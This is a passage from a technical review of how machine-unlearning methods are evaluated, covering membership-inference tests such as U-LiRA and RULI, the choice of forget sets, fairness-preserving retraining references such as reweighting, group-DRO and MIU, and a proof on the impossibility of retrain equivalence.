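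This is slightly generous, because the proper score takes the gap in each run before averaging. The 16.3-point gap in forget accuracy lowers the score by only 2.7 points. Group accuracy is also far from its target, but the other four gaps add up to 7 points, so the average gap is below 6 points.

A score of 94.3 may look good until one scores the original model in the same way. With no unlearning at all, it gets 93.3. The last column of the next table shows how much of the original model's total gap each method closed:

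| Model | Forget accuracy | Published score (reweighted retraining) | Recomputed score (plain retraining) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0 | – | 93.3 | 0% |
| L1-sparse | 74.1 | 98.3 | 94.3 | 15% |
| MIU | 74.7 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 28% |
| SalUn | 66.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 69% |
| SCRUB | 65.4 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 72% |

Changing the reference reverses the ranking of the four methods. Calculated from the means, the original model would score about 97.7 against reweighted retraining, which aims to preserve the group's original accuracy. SCRUB and SalUn would both score 97.2, lower than the original model with no unlearning. Against plain retraining, SCRUB scores 98.1 even though its forget accuracy is 7.6 points too high.

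### A membership attack that finds almost only members

One of the six metrics, the simple membership inference attack, is almost uninformative on FairFace. For the retrained model, the attack classified only 0.9% of the forget set as non-members of the training data. That model was not trained on any of those faces, so the attack was wrong about more than 99% of them. For the original model, which was trained on all of them, the attack classified 0.2% as non-members.

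An evaluator therefore has a range of only 0.7 points for distinguishing a model that trained on the faces from one that didn't. All four unlearned models scored between 0.2% and 1.0%. Any method's gap on this metric will probably be close to zero, which raises its average score.

The attack probably fails because it applies a single rule to everyone's loss. The retrained model correctly classifies only 66.8% of retained faces and 56.5% of test faces, so many losses on seen and unseen faces must overlap. If the retained set is also much larger than the held-out set, a classifier can be right most of the time by always predicting "member".

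The attack separates the models better on Waterbirds, where it classified 54.8% of the forget set as non-members for the retrained model and 33.3% for the original. But that forget set has only 28 pictures, so the difference is about six pictures.

Kurmanji and colleagues designed a more direct attack. It trains a classifier on half of the forgotten examples and half of the unseen ones to tell the two apart, then tests it on the rest. If unlearning has worked, the classifier should do no better than guessing. But the classifier still applies one rule to all examples.

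### Forget sets that retraining classifies perfectly

The choice of forget set can also make a method look good. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the examples whose influence is hardest to remove. They gave each training example $z_i$ a variable $w_i$, equal to one if the example goes into the forget set and zero if it stays, and solved

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(\theta_u(w);z_i\big)+\gamma\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

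where $\theta_u(w)$ is the model after unlearning the chosen examples and $\ell$ is its loss. The number of chosen examples is fixed in advance, and $\gamma$ controls a small penalty that stabilises the search. The search looks for examples that the model still classifies well after a method has tried to make it forget them.

Each change to $w$ also changes the unlearned model, so the gradient would normally take a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues avoid this by unlearning with only the sign of each gradient. A sign doesn't change when its input changes slightly, so they can treat the unlearned model as fixed while they update $w$. They then unlearn again with the new $w$ and repeat the process for about 20 rounds.

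For a tenth of CIFAR-10, they compared the resulting "worst-case" forget set with random ones. The average difference covers forget, retained and test accuracy and the attack score, and lower is better:

| Model | Random: forget accuracy | Random: average difference | Worst case: forget accuracy | Worst case: average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.7 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| CF-k | 100.0 | 4.36 | 100.0 | 0.08 |
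| SCRUB | 87.6 | 9.91 | 100.0 | 0.82 |
| SalUn | 98.5 | 1.89 | 99.0 | 24.51 |

CF-k trains only the last few layers of the original model on the retained set, and it barely changes the model. On random forget sets, its forget accuracy is about five points higher than the retrained model's. On the worst-case set, the two almost match, because the retrained model also classifies every deleted picture correctly. The original model had learned nearly all its training pictures, so it would match the retrained model's forget accuracy there too.

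Fan and colleagues interpret the 100% as a sign that even retraining struggles to erase these examples. That is hard to accept if retraining is the reference, since the retrained model never used them. A better explanation is that the pictures are redundant, which their other results support. Models trained without the worst-case set did about as well on test images as models trained on subsets picked by established selection methods. In CelebA, the search mostly chose blond women, a group that the model classifies easily. These forget sets are therefore the worst case for a test based on accuracy, because accuracy can't show whether a method removed the examples or did nothing.

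SalUn does badly on the worst-case set for a different reason. It still classifies 99% of the pictures correctly, so forget accuracy alone does not reveal the problem. But its training on wrong labels changes its confidence so much that the attack classifies 96% of the pictures as non-members, compared with 0% for the retrained model.

### Testing one example at a time

A model's confidence in a picture's label is weak evidence that it was trained on the picture unless one knows how difficult the picture is to classify. A model may be 90% confident in the label of an ordinary photograph of a dog without having been trained on it, but the same confidence for a blurred, oddly cropped photograph may be strong evidence that it was.

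Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack called U-LiRA that makes a separate judgement for each example. It adapts LiRA, an earlier membership attack, to unlearning. The attacker needs many *shadow models*, which are models trained only to show what unlearning and retraining typically produce. For one example $(x,y)$ the attack works as follows:

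1. Train shadow models on random samples of the data, some with the example and some without.
2. Apply the unlearning method to the models that trained on the example.
3. Record each model's probability $p$ for the correct label and convert it to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to zero and one.
4. Fit one normal distribution, $\mathcal N(\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)$, to the values from models that unlearned the example, and another, $\mathcal N(\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)$, to those from models that never trained on it.
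5. Take the value $o$ from the model under test and compute

$$q=\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)} .$$

If $q$ is above one half, the attacker guesses that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it. Suppose for one portrait $o$ has a mean of 2 across the unlearned models and 0 across the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 82%, then $o\approx1.5$ and $q$ is about 0.73. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two distributions would be the same and $q$ would always be one half.

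To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From each classifier they unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 pictures from a single class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Each tested picture had 128 shadow models on each side of the comparison.

Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the simpler attack from Kurmanji and colleagues were each right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or L1-sparse, the simpler attack was right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The models were trained on half the data without the usual random crops and flips, so they reached only about 73% accuracy on test images. Such models may be easier to attack than more accurate ones.

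The results for individual pictures varied widely. Every method tested made some of the deleted pictures easier to identify than before. Unlearning also exposed people who hadn't asked for their pictures to be deleted. After NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retained set, the attack did better on nearly 70% of the retained pictures.

Hayes and colleagues think one cause is that a method has to stop at a single moment for the whole forget set, while different examples need different amounts of unlearning. SCRUB's stopping rule, for example, uses average error. The researchers tried to fix this on a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. They stopped unlearning each string once the model's confidence in it had dropped to the average for models that had never seen it. But the model's confidence in that string often kept falling, probably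 because unlearning the other strings taught the model to treat any random string as unlikely. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

### Testing the examples most at risk

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that U-LiRA mixes up two questions. Unlearning can change how a model responds to pictures it never trained on, so its confidence in such a picture may not resemble a retrained model's. Their test, RULI, therefore uses two ratios. Let $o$ be the model's converted confidence in an example $z$. The ratio for *privacy leakage* is

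$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{p(o\mid \text{the model trained on } z \text{ and unlearned it})}{p(o\mid \text{the model never trained on } z \text{ but unlearned other examples})} .$$

It measures what someone with only the unlearned model could find out about who had been in the data. The ratio for *efficacy* is

$$\Psi(z)=\frac{p(o\mid \text{the model trained on } z \text{ and unlearned it})}{p(o\mid \text{a retrained model that never trained on } z)} ,$$

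and it measures how easily an evaluator can tell unlearning from retraining. RULI estimates these probabilities with smooth curves fitted to the observed values, so it doesn't need them to follow a normal distribution.

Naderloui and colleagues also chose their targets more carefully. They ran the original LiRA attack on ordinary models to find 600 CIFAR-10 pictures that the models had strongly memorised and 600 that the models had barely memorised. They mixed the two kinds in the forget sets but measured leakage only on the strongly memorised ones. The 90 shadow models provided about 30 observations of each picture for each case.

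They report how many of the unlearned pictures an attack identifies if it may wrongly flag only 1% of those that the model never trained on. Guessing would identify 1%. The results for leakage, in per cent, were:

| Attack and target pictures | SCRUB: attack accuracy | SCRUB: identified | L1-sparse: attack accuracy | L1-sparse: identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, random pictures from one class | 53.8 | 1.1 | 50.2 | 0.5 |
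| U-LiRA, memorised pictures | 62.8 | 8.6 | 55.7 | 1.6 |
| RULI, random pictures from one class | 53.3 | 1.7 | 51.7 | 1.4 |
| RULI, memorised pictures | 65.5 | 11.8 | 54.4 | 1.4 |

For SCRUB, most of the increase came from the choice of pictures. U-LiRA's result rose from 1.1% on random pictures to 8.6% on memorised ones, and using RULI added three points. An evaluator who tested only random pictures would have concluded that SCRUB leaks almost nothing.

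Accuracy was a poor guide to this risk. In another comparison on memorised pictures, forget accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 7.5 points after SCRUB and 7.75 points after a version of gradient ascent. But RULI identified 8.5% of the pictures after SCRUB and 22.8% after gradient ascent.

L1-sparse leaked little even on memorised pictures, but RULI could tell its outputs from those of retrained models 81.1% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, RULI identified 23.3% of the unlearned pictures. Under the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ condition with $\delta=0$, the share identified can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-alarm rate, so, ignoring sampling error, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least $\ln 23.3\approx3.1$.

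This doesn't mean that L1-sparse remembered the deleted pictures, because its penalty on large weights can damage what the model learned from other data. In one experiment its accuracies on the forget, retained and test sets were 2.0, 5.0 and 2.4 points below those of retraining, which would give an average-gap score of about 96.9. But on the memorised pictures that were supposed to stay, L1-sparse scored 45.1% and retraining 96.2%. A clear mismatch with retraining can thus come from something other than incomplete forgetting. For SCRUB, the leakage result is better evidence of incomplete forgetting, because it compares unlearned models that differ only in whether they ever trained on the picture.

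### Rare data in language models

Memorised pictures need not come from a minority group. Wei, Li and colleagues tested rare data directly in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, where "minority" means any value that is uncommon in the training data. One of their datasets consists of emails from Enron, the former American energy company. Houston's area code, 713, appears in it 135,307 times, and Allentown's, 484, appears once.

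Each forget set was 1% of the training data. One was a random set of emails, and another contained real emails with the rarest area codes. The third set, the "canaries", contained the random set's emails with each area code replaced by the rarest one before training. If the canaries leak more than the random set, the area code must be the cause, since the rest of each email is identical. Similar tests used email domains and the year of judgment in cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

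Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and the larger Llama-2 7B, on these texts. They then applied seven unlearning methods, including SCRUB and gradient ascent, each with the same small computing budget. They evaluated the results with three membership attacks. One used the model's loss on a text, another divided that loss by the text's compressed size, and the third, Min-K%, used only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

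They summarise each attack with its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random forgotten text as more likely to be a member than a random test text. The leakage score compares this with the retrained model:

$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\theta_u)-\mathrm{AUC}(\theta_r)}{\mathrm{AUC}(\theta_r)} .$$

Zero means no difference from retraining, a positive score suggests incomplete forgetting, and a negative one suggests that the method went too far. With the loss attack on GPT-2, the scores for Enron phone numbers were:

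| Model | Random | Canaries | Rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |

For SCRUB, measured leakage was 92% higher for rare codes than in the standard random test. Wei and colleagues report that random tests understated leakage by at least 20% in almost all cases. Some results for Llama-2 went the other way. Gradient ascent scored −0.562 on random emails and −0.464 on rare ones, so it overshot on both, but by less on the rare ones.

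The table is stronger evidence about testing than about unlearning. Even without unlearning, leakage was 79% higher for rare codes than for random emails, so much of the difference was already in the original model. SCRUB also removed little of the leakage in either case, about 12% for random emails and 6% for rare codes. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result of the three forget sets.

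### The cost and limits of stronger tests

The main objection to per-example attacks is the amount of computation they need. People use unlearning to avoid retraining one model, but U-LiRA requires training hundreds. Hayes and colleagues created 2,400 models to test it on PaLM 2, a language model from Google, which was feasible only because they were fine-tuning on about 1,300 examples. RULI needs less computation because it uses each shadow model for many target examples at once. For 1,200 targets, Naderloui and colleagues put its computation at about 36 times that of training one shadow model, compared with 270 times for U-LiRA. That is acceptable for comparing methods on a benchmark, but not for checking every deletion request.

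Researchers have looked for versions that need less computation. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses only four reference models, trained on the retained set, and compares the tested model's confidence in each example with the reference models' average. It still reports an average gap too. Wei and colleagues use no shadow models and compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. This makes their tests feasible for larger models but weakens their attacks.

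Ranking unlearning methods with a single simple attack is risky, especially when their results are close. Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA and the simpler attack ranked the methods in a similar order, so the simpler attack might be enough to compare methods. But *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that either SalUn or another method, SFR-on, could look closer to retraining, depending on the attack.

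Even stronger attacks can reveal a difference from retraining but can't rule one out, because a better attack might succeed where they fail. U-LiRA can miss a difference when the confidence values don't follow a normal distribution, and the attack in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) reached up to 1.78 times the AUC of earlier ones. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* warns that no set of attacks can certify that nothing leaks. *SMI* (2026), which studies how to audit unlearned models, cites RULI as evidence that aggregate metrics alone are not enough.

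A result for one person in one model is also uncertain. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models that had unlearned the same picture and differed only in the order of the training data. U-LiRA's average $q$ was above 0.9, but it guessed wrong for ten of the models. It is better suited to showing how a method behaves over many runs.

Critics can also say that these attackers are unrealistic because they know the training procedure and can draw on similar data. Hayes and colleagues concede this for most settings but argue that a privacy test should assume a strong attacker, because a weak one gives false reassurance. De Min and colleagues ran only the simple attack on FairFace, so their results cannot show whether a stronger attacker could pick out the people who asked for deletion.

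## The view that plain retraining is the wrong target for small groups

When many members of a group withdraw their data, retraining can harm the members who did not. De Min and colleagues removed 90% of the African Americans aged 20 to 29 from FairFace and retrained the model. Accuracy on new faces from that group fell from 69.0% to 37.1%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 0.6 points. An unlearning method that matched retraining perfectly would do the same harm and still get a nearly perfect score.

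De Min and colleagues therefore want unlearning to remove the deleted data while keeping the original model's accuracy on every group. In their example, many young men ask a recommendation system to forget them, and its recommendations for other young men could then become so poor that the system is useless to them. Retraining can also cause this problem with text. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, deleting half of one group and retraining lowered accuracy on that group's new pairs from 59.3% to 50.8%.

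### How uneven deletion requests are

The argument matters most if some groups ask for deletion more often than others. De Min and colleagues cite two studies to show that they do, but neither measured requests to delete data from a model. The first, *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), analysed requests to Google to remove links from search results for a person's name. Of the requested links to news sites, 22.3% concerned crimes and 22.1% professional wrongdoing, which gives the 44.4% that De Min and colleagues quote. Across all kinds of site, the two categories made up about 17% of requested links.

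The requests were also uneven in other ways. France produced about 12 requested links per thousand internet users, compared with about 7 in Germany and the United Kingdom. Just 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management services, accounted for 16% of the links. But Bertram and colleagues sorted requesters by country and role, such as minor or politician, so we can't tell from their figures whether requests differ by ethnicity or gender.

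The second study, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), is the source for the claim that wealthier and more educated people ask for deletion more often, but it takes that claim from two earlier works and does not test it. The researchers simulated uneven requests by deleting half of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group from three datasets, including census records used to predict income. Retraining a small neural network changed its fairness only slightly, perhaps because many similar people remained in the data. Uneven deletion therefore doesn't always do the kind of harm seen on FairFace.

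There are still good reasons to expect concentrated requests. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw all their novels from a language model's training data. They call such requests "collective" because people whose data the model used coordinate to make them. A group organised this way could produce a high deletion share even if its members would rarely have asked on their own.

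### Reweighted retraining

To protect the depleted group, De Min and colleagues retrain on the retained set but sample the group's remaining members more often. Let $n_g$ be the number of training examples in group $g$ before deletion and $r_g$ the number left afterwards. Each remaining example gets the weight $\alpha_g = n_g/r_g$, and the chance of drawing example $i$ from the retained set is

$$P(i)=\frac{\alpha_{g(i)}}{\sum_{j\in R}\alpha_{g(j)}},$$

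where $g(i)$ is the group of example $i$.

Suppose a group has 100 members in a dataset of 1,000, and 90 of them withdraw. The ten who remain each get a weight of $100/10=10$, and the other 900 people keep a weight of 1. The weights add to $10\times10+900=1{,}000$, so each of the ten has a 1% chance of being drawn and everyone else a 0.1% chance. The group supplies 10% of the draws, as it did before the deletions. In plain retraining it would supply only 10 in 910, or about 1.1%.

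This method restores the group's share of the draws, but not the variety of its examples. The next table gives accuracy on new images from the group after De Min and colleagues deleted 90% of it. The last column, calculated from their averages, is the fraction of the lost accuracy that reweighting recovered.

| Dataset | Original | Plain retraining | Reweighted retraining | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
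| CelebA | 41.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 67% |
| FairFace | 69.0 | 37.1 | 53.9 | 53% |
| Waterbirds | 55.9 | 41.7 | 43.0 | 9% |

Only about six of the 56 waterbirds on land remain at this deletion share, and training uses each of them about nine times as often as other images. De Min and colleagues think the network overfits, meaning it learns those few pictures in detail without getting much better at recognising other waterbirds on land. If a whole group withdraws, the method cannot help because nobody is left to sample.

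Reweighting is also designed to restore the original model's behaviour, which may have been unfair to begin with. In the 50% experiment on CelebA, the original model classified only 40.6% of new blond men as blond, and the reweighted model classified 41.3% correctly. On FairFace, reweighting helped the depleted group but not the group with the lowest accuracy. The lowest group accuracy was 9.4% for the original model, 8.3% after plain retraining and 6.1% after reweighted retraining.

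### Group-DRO as a reference

An engineer who wants a fairer model could retrain with *group-DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to improve accuracy on the group that a model serves worst. It looks for the parameters that make the highest average loss of any group as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{|R_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R_g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big),$$

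where $R_g$ contains the retained examples from group $g$. During training, groups with high losses get more weight. Reweighted retraining, by contrast, sets its weights from the number of deletions, whatever the model's accuracy.

De Min and colleagues compared the three ways of retraining at a deletion share of 50%. For equalized odds, lower is fairer.

| Dataset and model | Forget accuracy | Group accuracy | Test accuracy | Equalized odds |
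|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 41.9 | 40.6 | 95.9 | 24.2 |
| CelebA, plain | 31.3 | 34.4 | 95.9 | 27.0 |
| CelebA, reweighted | 39.7 | 41.3 | 95.8 | 23.9 |
| CelebA, group-DRO | 67.4 | 63.1 | 95.1 | 12.5 |
| Waterbirds, original | 84.5 | 56.6 | 87.7 | 26.2 |
| Waterbirds, plain | 52.4 | 49.4 | 86.5 | 30.4 |
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 59.5 | 51.6 | 87.2 | 28.3 |
| Waterbirds, group-DRO | 89.3 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 7.3 |
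| FairFace, original | 79.0 | 71.2 | 57.2 | 5.4 |
| FairFace, plain | 57.8 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 9.2 |
| FairFace, reweighted | 69.3 | 69.6 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| FairFace, group-DRO | 56.3 | 57.4 | 51.4 | 2.3 |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, group-DRO helped the small group far more than reweighting did. On FairFace, it lowered accuracy both for the depleted group and overall. De Min and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many groups, which make optimisation difficult. Group-DRO also needs its own tuning, whereas reweighting worked with the original model's settings.

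They reject group-DRO as a reference mainly because of its forget accuracy, which was 67.4% on CelebA. The original model's was only 41.9%, even though it had trained on those photographs. They ask whether a method that aimed for such a target and raised forget accuracy from 70% to 80% would have unlearned anything.

The group-DRO model trained only on the retained set, so it cannot have learned anything from the deleted photographs. Its forget accuracy rose because the training procedure changed, and its accuracy on new blond men rose by a similar amount. An unlearned model starts from the original weights, so the same rise could come from better treatment of the group or from the influence of the deleted photographs. An engineer without a retrained model could not easily tell which.

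Reweighted retraining has a milder version of this problem. De Min and colleagues chose it as their reference because its test accuracy, group accuracy and equalized odds were closest to the original model's. But, as on FairFace, a reference this close to the original model barely distinguishes unlearning from doing nothing. On CelebA, the original model and MIU with reweighted sampling both have an average-gap score of 99.2, calculated from the published means.

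### SCRUB between two references

The choice of reference can decide whether a method appears to forget too little or too much. These are SCRUB's forget accuracies on FairFace, without reweighted sampling:

| Deletion share | Plain retraining | SCRUB | Reweighted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.7 | 78.7 | 72.0 |
| 50% | 57.8 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| 90% | 38.5 | 52.7 | 53.6 |

At a share of 50%, SCRUB's forget accuracy is above that of plain retraining but 3.9 points below that of reweighted retraining, so it forgot too little by the first standard and too much by the second. At 90%, its forget accuracy is far above the plain model's but almost matches the reweighted model's. At 10%, the two references are nearly identical, so SCRUB's forget accuracy is about 7 points too high by either standard.

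At the 50% share, reweighted retraining has a forget accuracy 11.5 points above plain retraining, although it never used the deleted faces. Accuracy above plain retraining is therefore weak evidence of leftover influence when the two models were trained with different sampling. This version of SCRUB sampled the retained faces at their ordinary rates, so plain retraining is the closer comparison. De Min and colleagues also ran SCRUB with reweighted sampling, and its forget accuracy was 73.4%, 4.1 points above reweighted retraining. Both versions of SCRUB had higher forget accuracy than the retrained model with matching sampling, but the gap was smaller for the reweighted version.

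The same caution applies to the minority groups on which SCRUB had much higher accuracy than plain retraining. Some people would want an unlearning method to keep that accuracy, as long as it did not depend on the deleted faces.

### How MIU tries to protect the group

De Min and colleagues developed Mutual Information-aware Machine Unlearning (MIU) to make a model forget the deleted examples without a large loss of accuracy for the group those examples belong to. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Here the quantities are a person's group and the model's *features*, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image before it chooses a label.

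MIU estimates mutual information with a second, small network, $T$. This network learns to give high scores to features paired with their true group $g$ and low scores to features paired with a randomly chosen group $g'$. With $z$ for the features, the estimate is

$$M=\mathbb{E}\big[T(z,g)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(z,g')}\big].$$

If the features reveal nothing about the group, $T$ cannot separate the true pairs from the random ones, and $M$ is close to zero. MIU then trains the original model to minimise

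$$L_{\omega(R)}(\theta)\;+\;M_F(\theta)\;+\;\lambda\big(M_{\omega(R)}(\theta)-M_{\omega(R)}(\theta_o)\big)^2,$$

where $\omega(R)$ is the retained set with reweighted sampling and $\theta_o$ is the original model.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the retained set, which preserves the model's general ability. The second term unlearns the deleted examples by making their features less informative about their group. A group combines a label and an attribute, so this also weakens the connection between a deleted portrait and the label "blond". The third term keeps the relation between features and groups on the retained set close to that in the original model. The engineer sets the third term's strength with $\lambda$, and De Min and colleagues recommend $\lambda=1$ when in doubt.

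MIU alternates between the unlearning term and the other two, and drops the unlearning term after five of the ten epochs. Estimating mutual information adds about 3% to the unlearning time on CelebA and FairFace, but about 80% on the much smaller Waterbirds. With reweighted sampling at the 50% share, MIU had the best average-gap scores on CelebA (99.0) and Waterbirds (96.9), and tied with SCRUB on FairFace (98.7). These scores measure closeness to reweighted retraining, so checking whether MIU forgets the deleted people requires a separate test.

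MIU also requires a group label for every person. De Min and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a company may have no labels for its users' ethnicity and may find them hard to obtain.

Two other methods address related problems. The method in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng et al., 2026) first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting the retained examples less closely related to it, then repairs the damage to retained examples that resemble the deleted ones. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with biased datasets, including Waterbirds. Its method splits the forget set in two by how sharply the loss changes around each example, and uses each part to update a different set of parameters.

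### Making fairness part of training

The conflict between fairness and matching retraining is smaller if the original training procedure already includes a fairness goal. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, took this approach before MIU existed. They trained linear classifiers with an ordinary loss plus $\gamma L_{\text{fair}}$, where $\gamma$ controls the importance of fairness and

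$$L_{\text{fair}}=\left(\frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i\in a}\sum_{j\in b}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y_j]\,\big(\langle x_i,\theta\rangle-\langle x_j,\theta\rangle\big)\right)^{2}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two groups with $n_a$ and $n_b$ members, and $\langle x_i,\theta\rangle$ is the model's score for person $i$. The sum compares people from different groups who have the same true label. If the model predicts who will repay a loan, for example, the sum penalises it for scoring one group's reliable borrowers lower than the other's.

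Deletion is harder when a fair loss compares people with one another, because each person is part of many comparisons. Earlier methods with formal guarantees, such as Guo and colleagues' method, assumed that the loss was a sum of separate contributions from each person. Oesterling and colleagues calculate how a deletion changes all the comparisons, then correct the parameters in one step. They also add random noise during training. The resulting model has an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee of closeness to one retrained with the same fair loss. In experiments with random deletions and with deletions from minority and majority groups, it stayed close to the retrained model in accuracy and fairness.

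Their proof requires a convex loss, so it does not cover deep networks such as ResNet-18, but the general idea still applies to them. If an engineer decides before any training that a group should supply 10% of the draws, retraining with the same procedure will keep that share after deletions. Reweighted retraining and retraining are then the same, so there is only one reference. De Min and colleagues trained their original models without such a rule and added the weights only after the deletions.

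### Reporting fairness separately

Defenders of plain retraining can accept that deletion harms small groups and still object to changing the reference. In their view, forgetting concerns the influence of the deleted data, while fairness concerns how the model treats people now. An engineer can measure and report both. Cianfarani and Cohen separate the two by listing group fairness with test accuracy among the measures of a model's performance after deletion and leaving it out of their definition of exact unlearning.

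The average-gap score counts any difference from the reference as an error, even when the unlearned model performs better on the depleted group. At a deletion share of 90% on FairFace, MIU with reweighted sampling correctly classified 63.5% of new faces from that group, compared with 53.9% for reweighted retraining. The extra 9.6 points lowered MIU's score, whether they are a real benefit to the group or a trace of the deleted faces.

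De Min and several of the same co-authors later used a different target in *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that answer questions about pictures of people. Their benchmark, FAIRGET, contains 4,000 fictitious people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They train a model on half of these people, then make it forget some who come mostly or entirely from one group, such as wealthy older people. They use the other half to check whether the model's answers about people it was not trained on, such as guesses about their wealth, now depend on age, gender or ethnicity.

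For forgetting, the target is the performance of a retrained model. For fairness, it is a *demographic parity* gap of zero, meaning the model gives a particular answer equally often for people with and without the protected attribute. Unlike reweighting, which can preserve unfairness in the original model, this target does not. There may be no single model that meets both targets, but Orsingher and colleagues still combine them in an average.

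After unlearning with FAUN, the new method from Orsingher and colleagues, the model could still answer 41.97% of the questions about the forgotten people, compared with 42.31% after SimNPO, an existing method. The demographic parity gap was 6.35 for FAUN and 25.19 for SimNPO. Two methods can thus remove a similar amount of information while the resulting models differ greatly in how fairly they treat other people. FAUN also works without group labels, while MIU requires them, which Orsingher and colleagues call highly impractical.

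Reporting results separately for each group also matters when bias moves to another group. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort CelebA portraits into young and old men and women. They then removed the model's representation of the phrase "a photo of a young woman". Accuracy on young women fell to zero, while accuracy on old women rose by 61 to 71 percentage points across three versions of CLIP. The gain is probably not good evidence that the model recognized old women better, because after the removal it tended to label women of any age as old.

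This experiment suppressed a category rather than deleting anyone's training data, so Haruna and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison. They propose a *redistribution score*, the average absolute change in accuracy across the groups that were supposed to stay the same. They also tested removing the direction in the image features that separates young women from everyone else. In the smallest version of CLIP, accuracy on young women was still 64.3% afterward, while accuracy fell by about 30 points for young men and 34 for old men.

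## The view that equivalence to retraining cannot define or prove forgetting

De Min and colleagues would train the reference model differently, but they still compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. Other researchers doubt the comparison itself. Some unlearning methods may be unable to reach any particular retrained model, training on different data can produce the same parameters, and companies can rarely afford to retrain their largest language models.

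### Models that learned the same data in a different order

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on examples of following instructions, then on mathematics, and finally on refusals of dangerous requests. Two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up with different parameters.

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) asked whether one unlearning method could bring both models to the same retrained model. They studied *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Most practical methods for large language models are local, because revisiting even a small part of the retained set can take too much computation.

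Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Each training stage fits one dataset while keeping the parameters close to their previous values:

$$\min_\theta\;\|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2 .$$

One model trains on dataset $A$ and then $B$, and the other on $B$ and then $A$. Both then unlearn the same $k$ examples, with inputs $X_F$ and labels $y_F$, by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$:

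$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_F^\top\big(X_F\theta_{t-1}-y_F\big).$$

Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two models' parameters after $t$ steps. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels and leaves

$$\Delta_t=(I+M_F)\,\Delta_{t-1}=(I+M_F)^t\,\Delta_0,\qquad M_F=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_F^\top X_F .$$

Every step multiplies the difference by the same matrix. The part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget inputs, $P\Delta_0$, grows with each step, while the rest doesn't change. When the data come from continuous distributions, $P\Delta_0$ is almost certainly not zero, since the two orders would agree exactly only by coincidence.

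Suppose each model has a single parameter, the forget set is one example with input 1 and label 1, and $2\eta=0.1$. Two models start with parameters 2.0 and 2.1. Each step increases a parameter's distance from 1 by 10%, so after 50 steps the gap between the two parameters has grown from 0.1 to about 11.7.

The theorem covers the general case. Let $d$ be the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs, where $m$ is at least $k$. After enough steps,

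$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)},\theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma^2\,\|P\Delta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly the test predictions respond to differences in the forget directions, and $\rho$ is an average growth rate over those directions. Both are positive. The part of the difference that doesn't grow could cancel at most a fixed amount of the growing part, so the proof starts from the point where the growing part is at least twice that amount.

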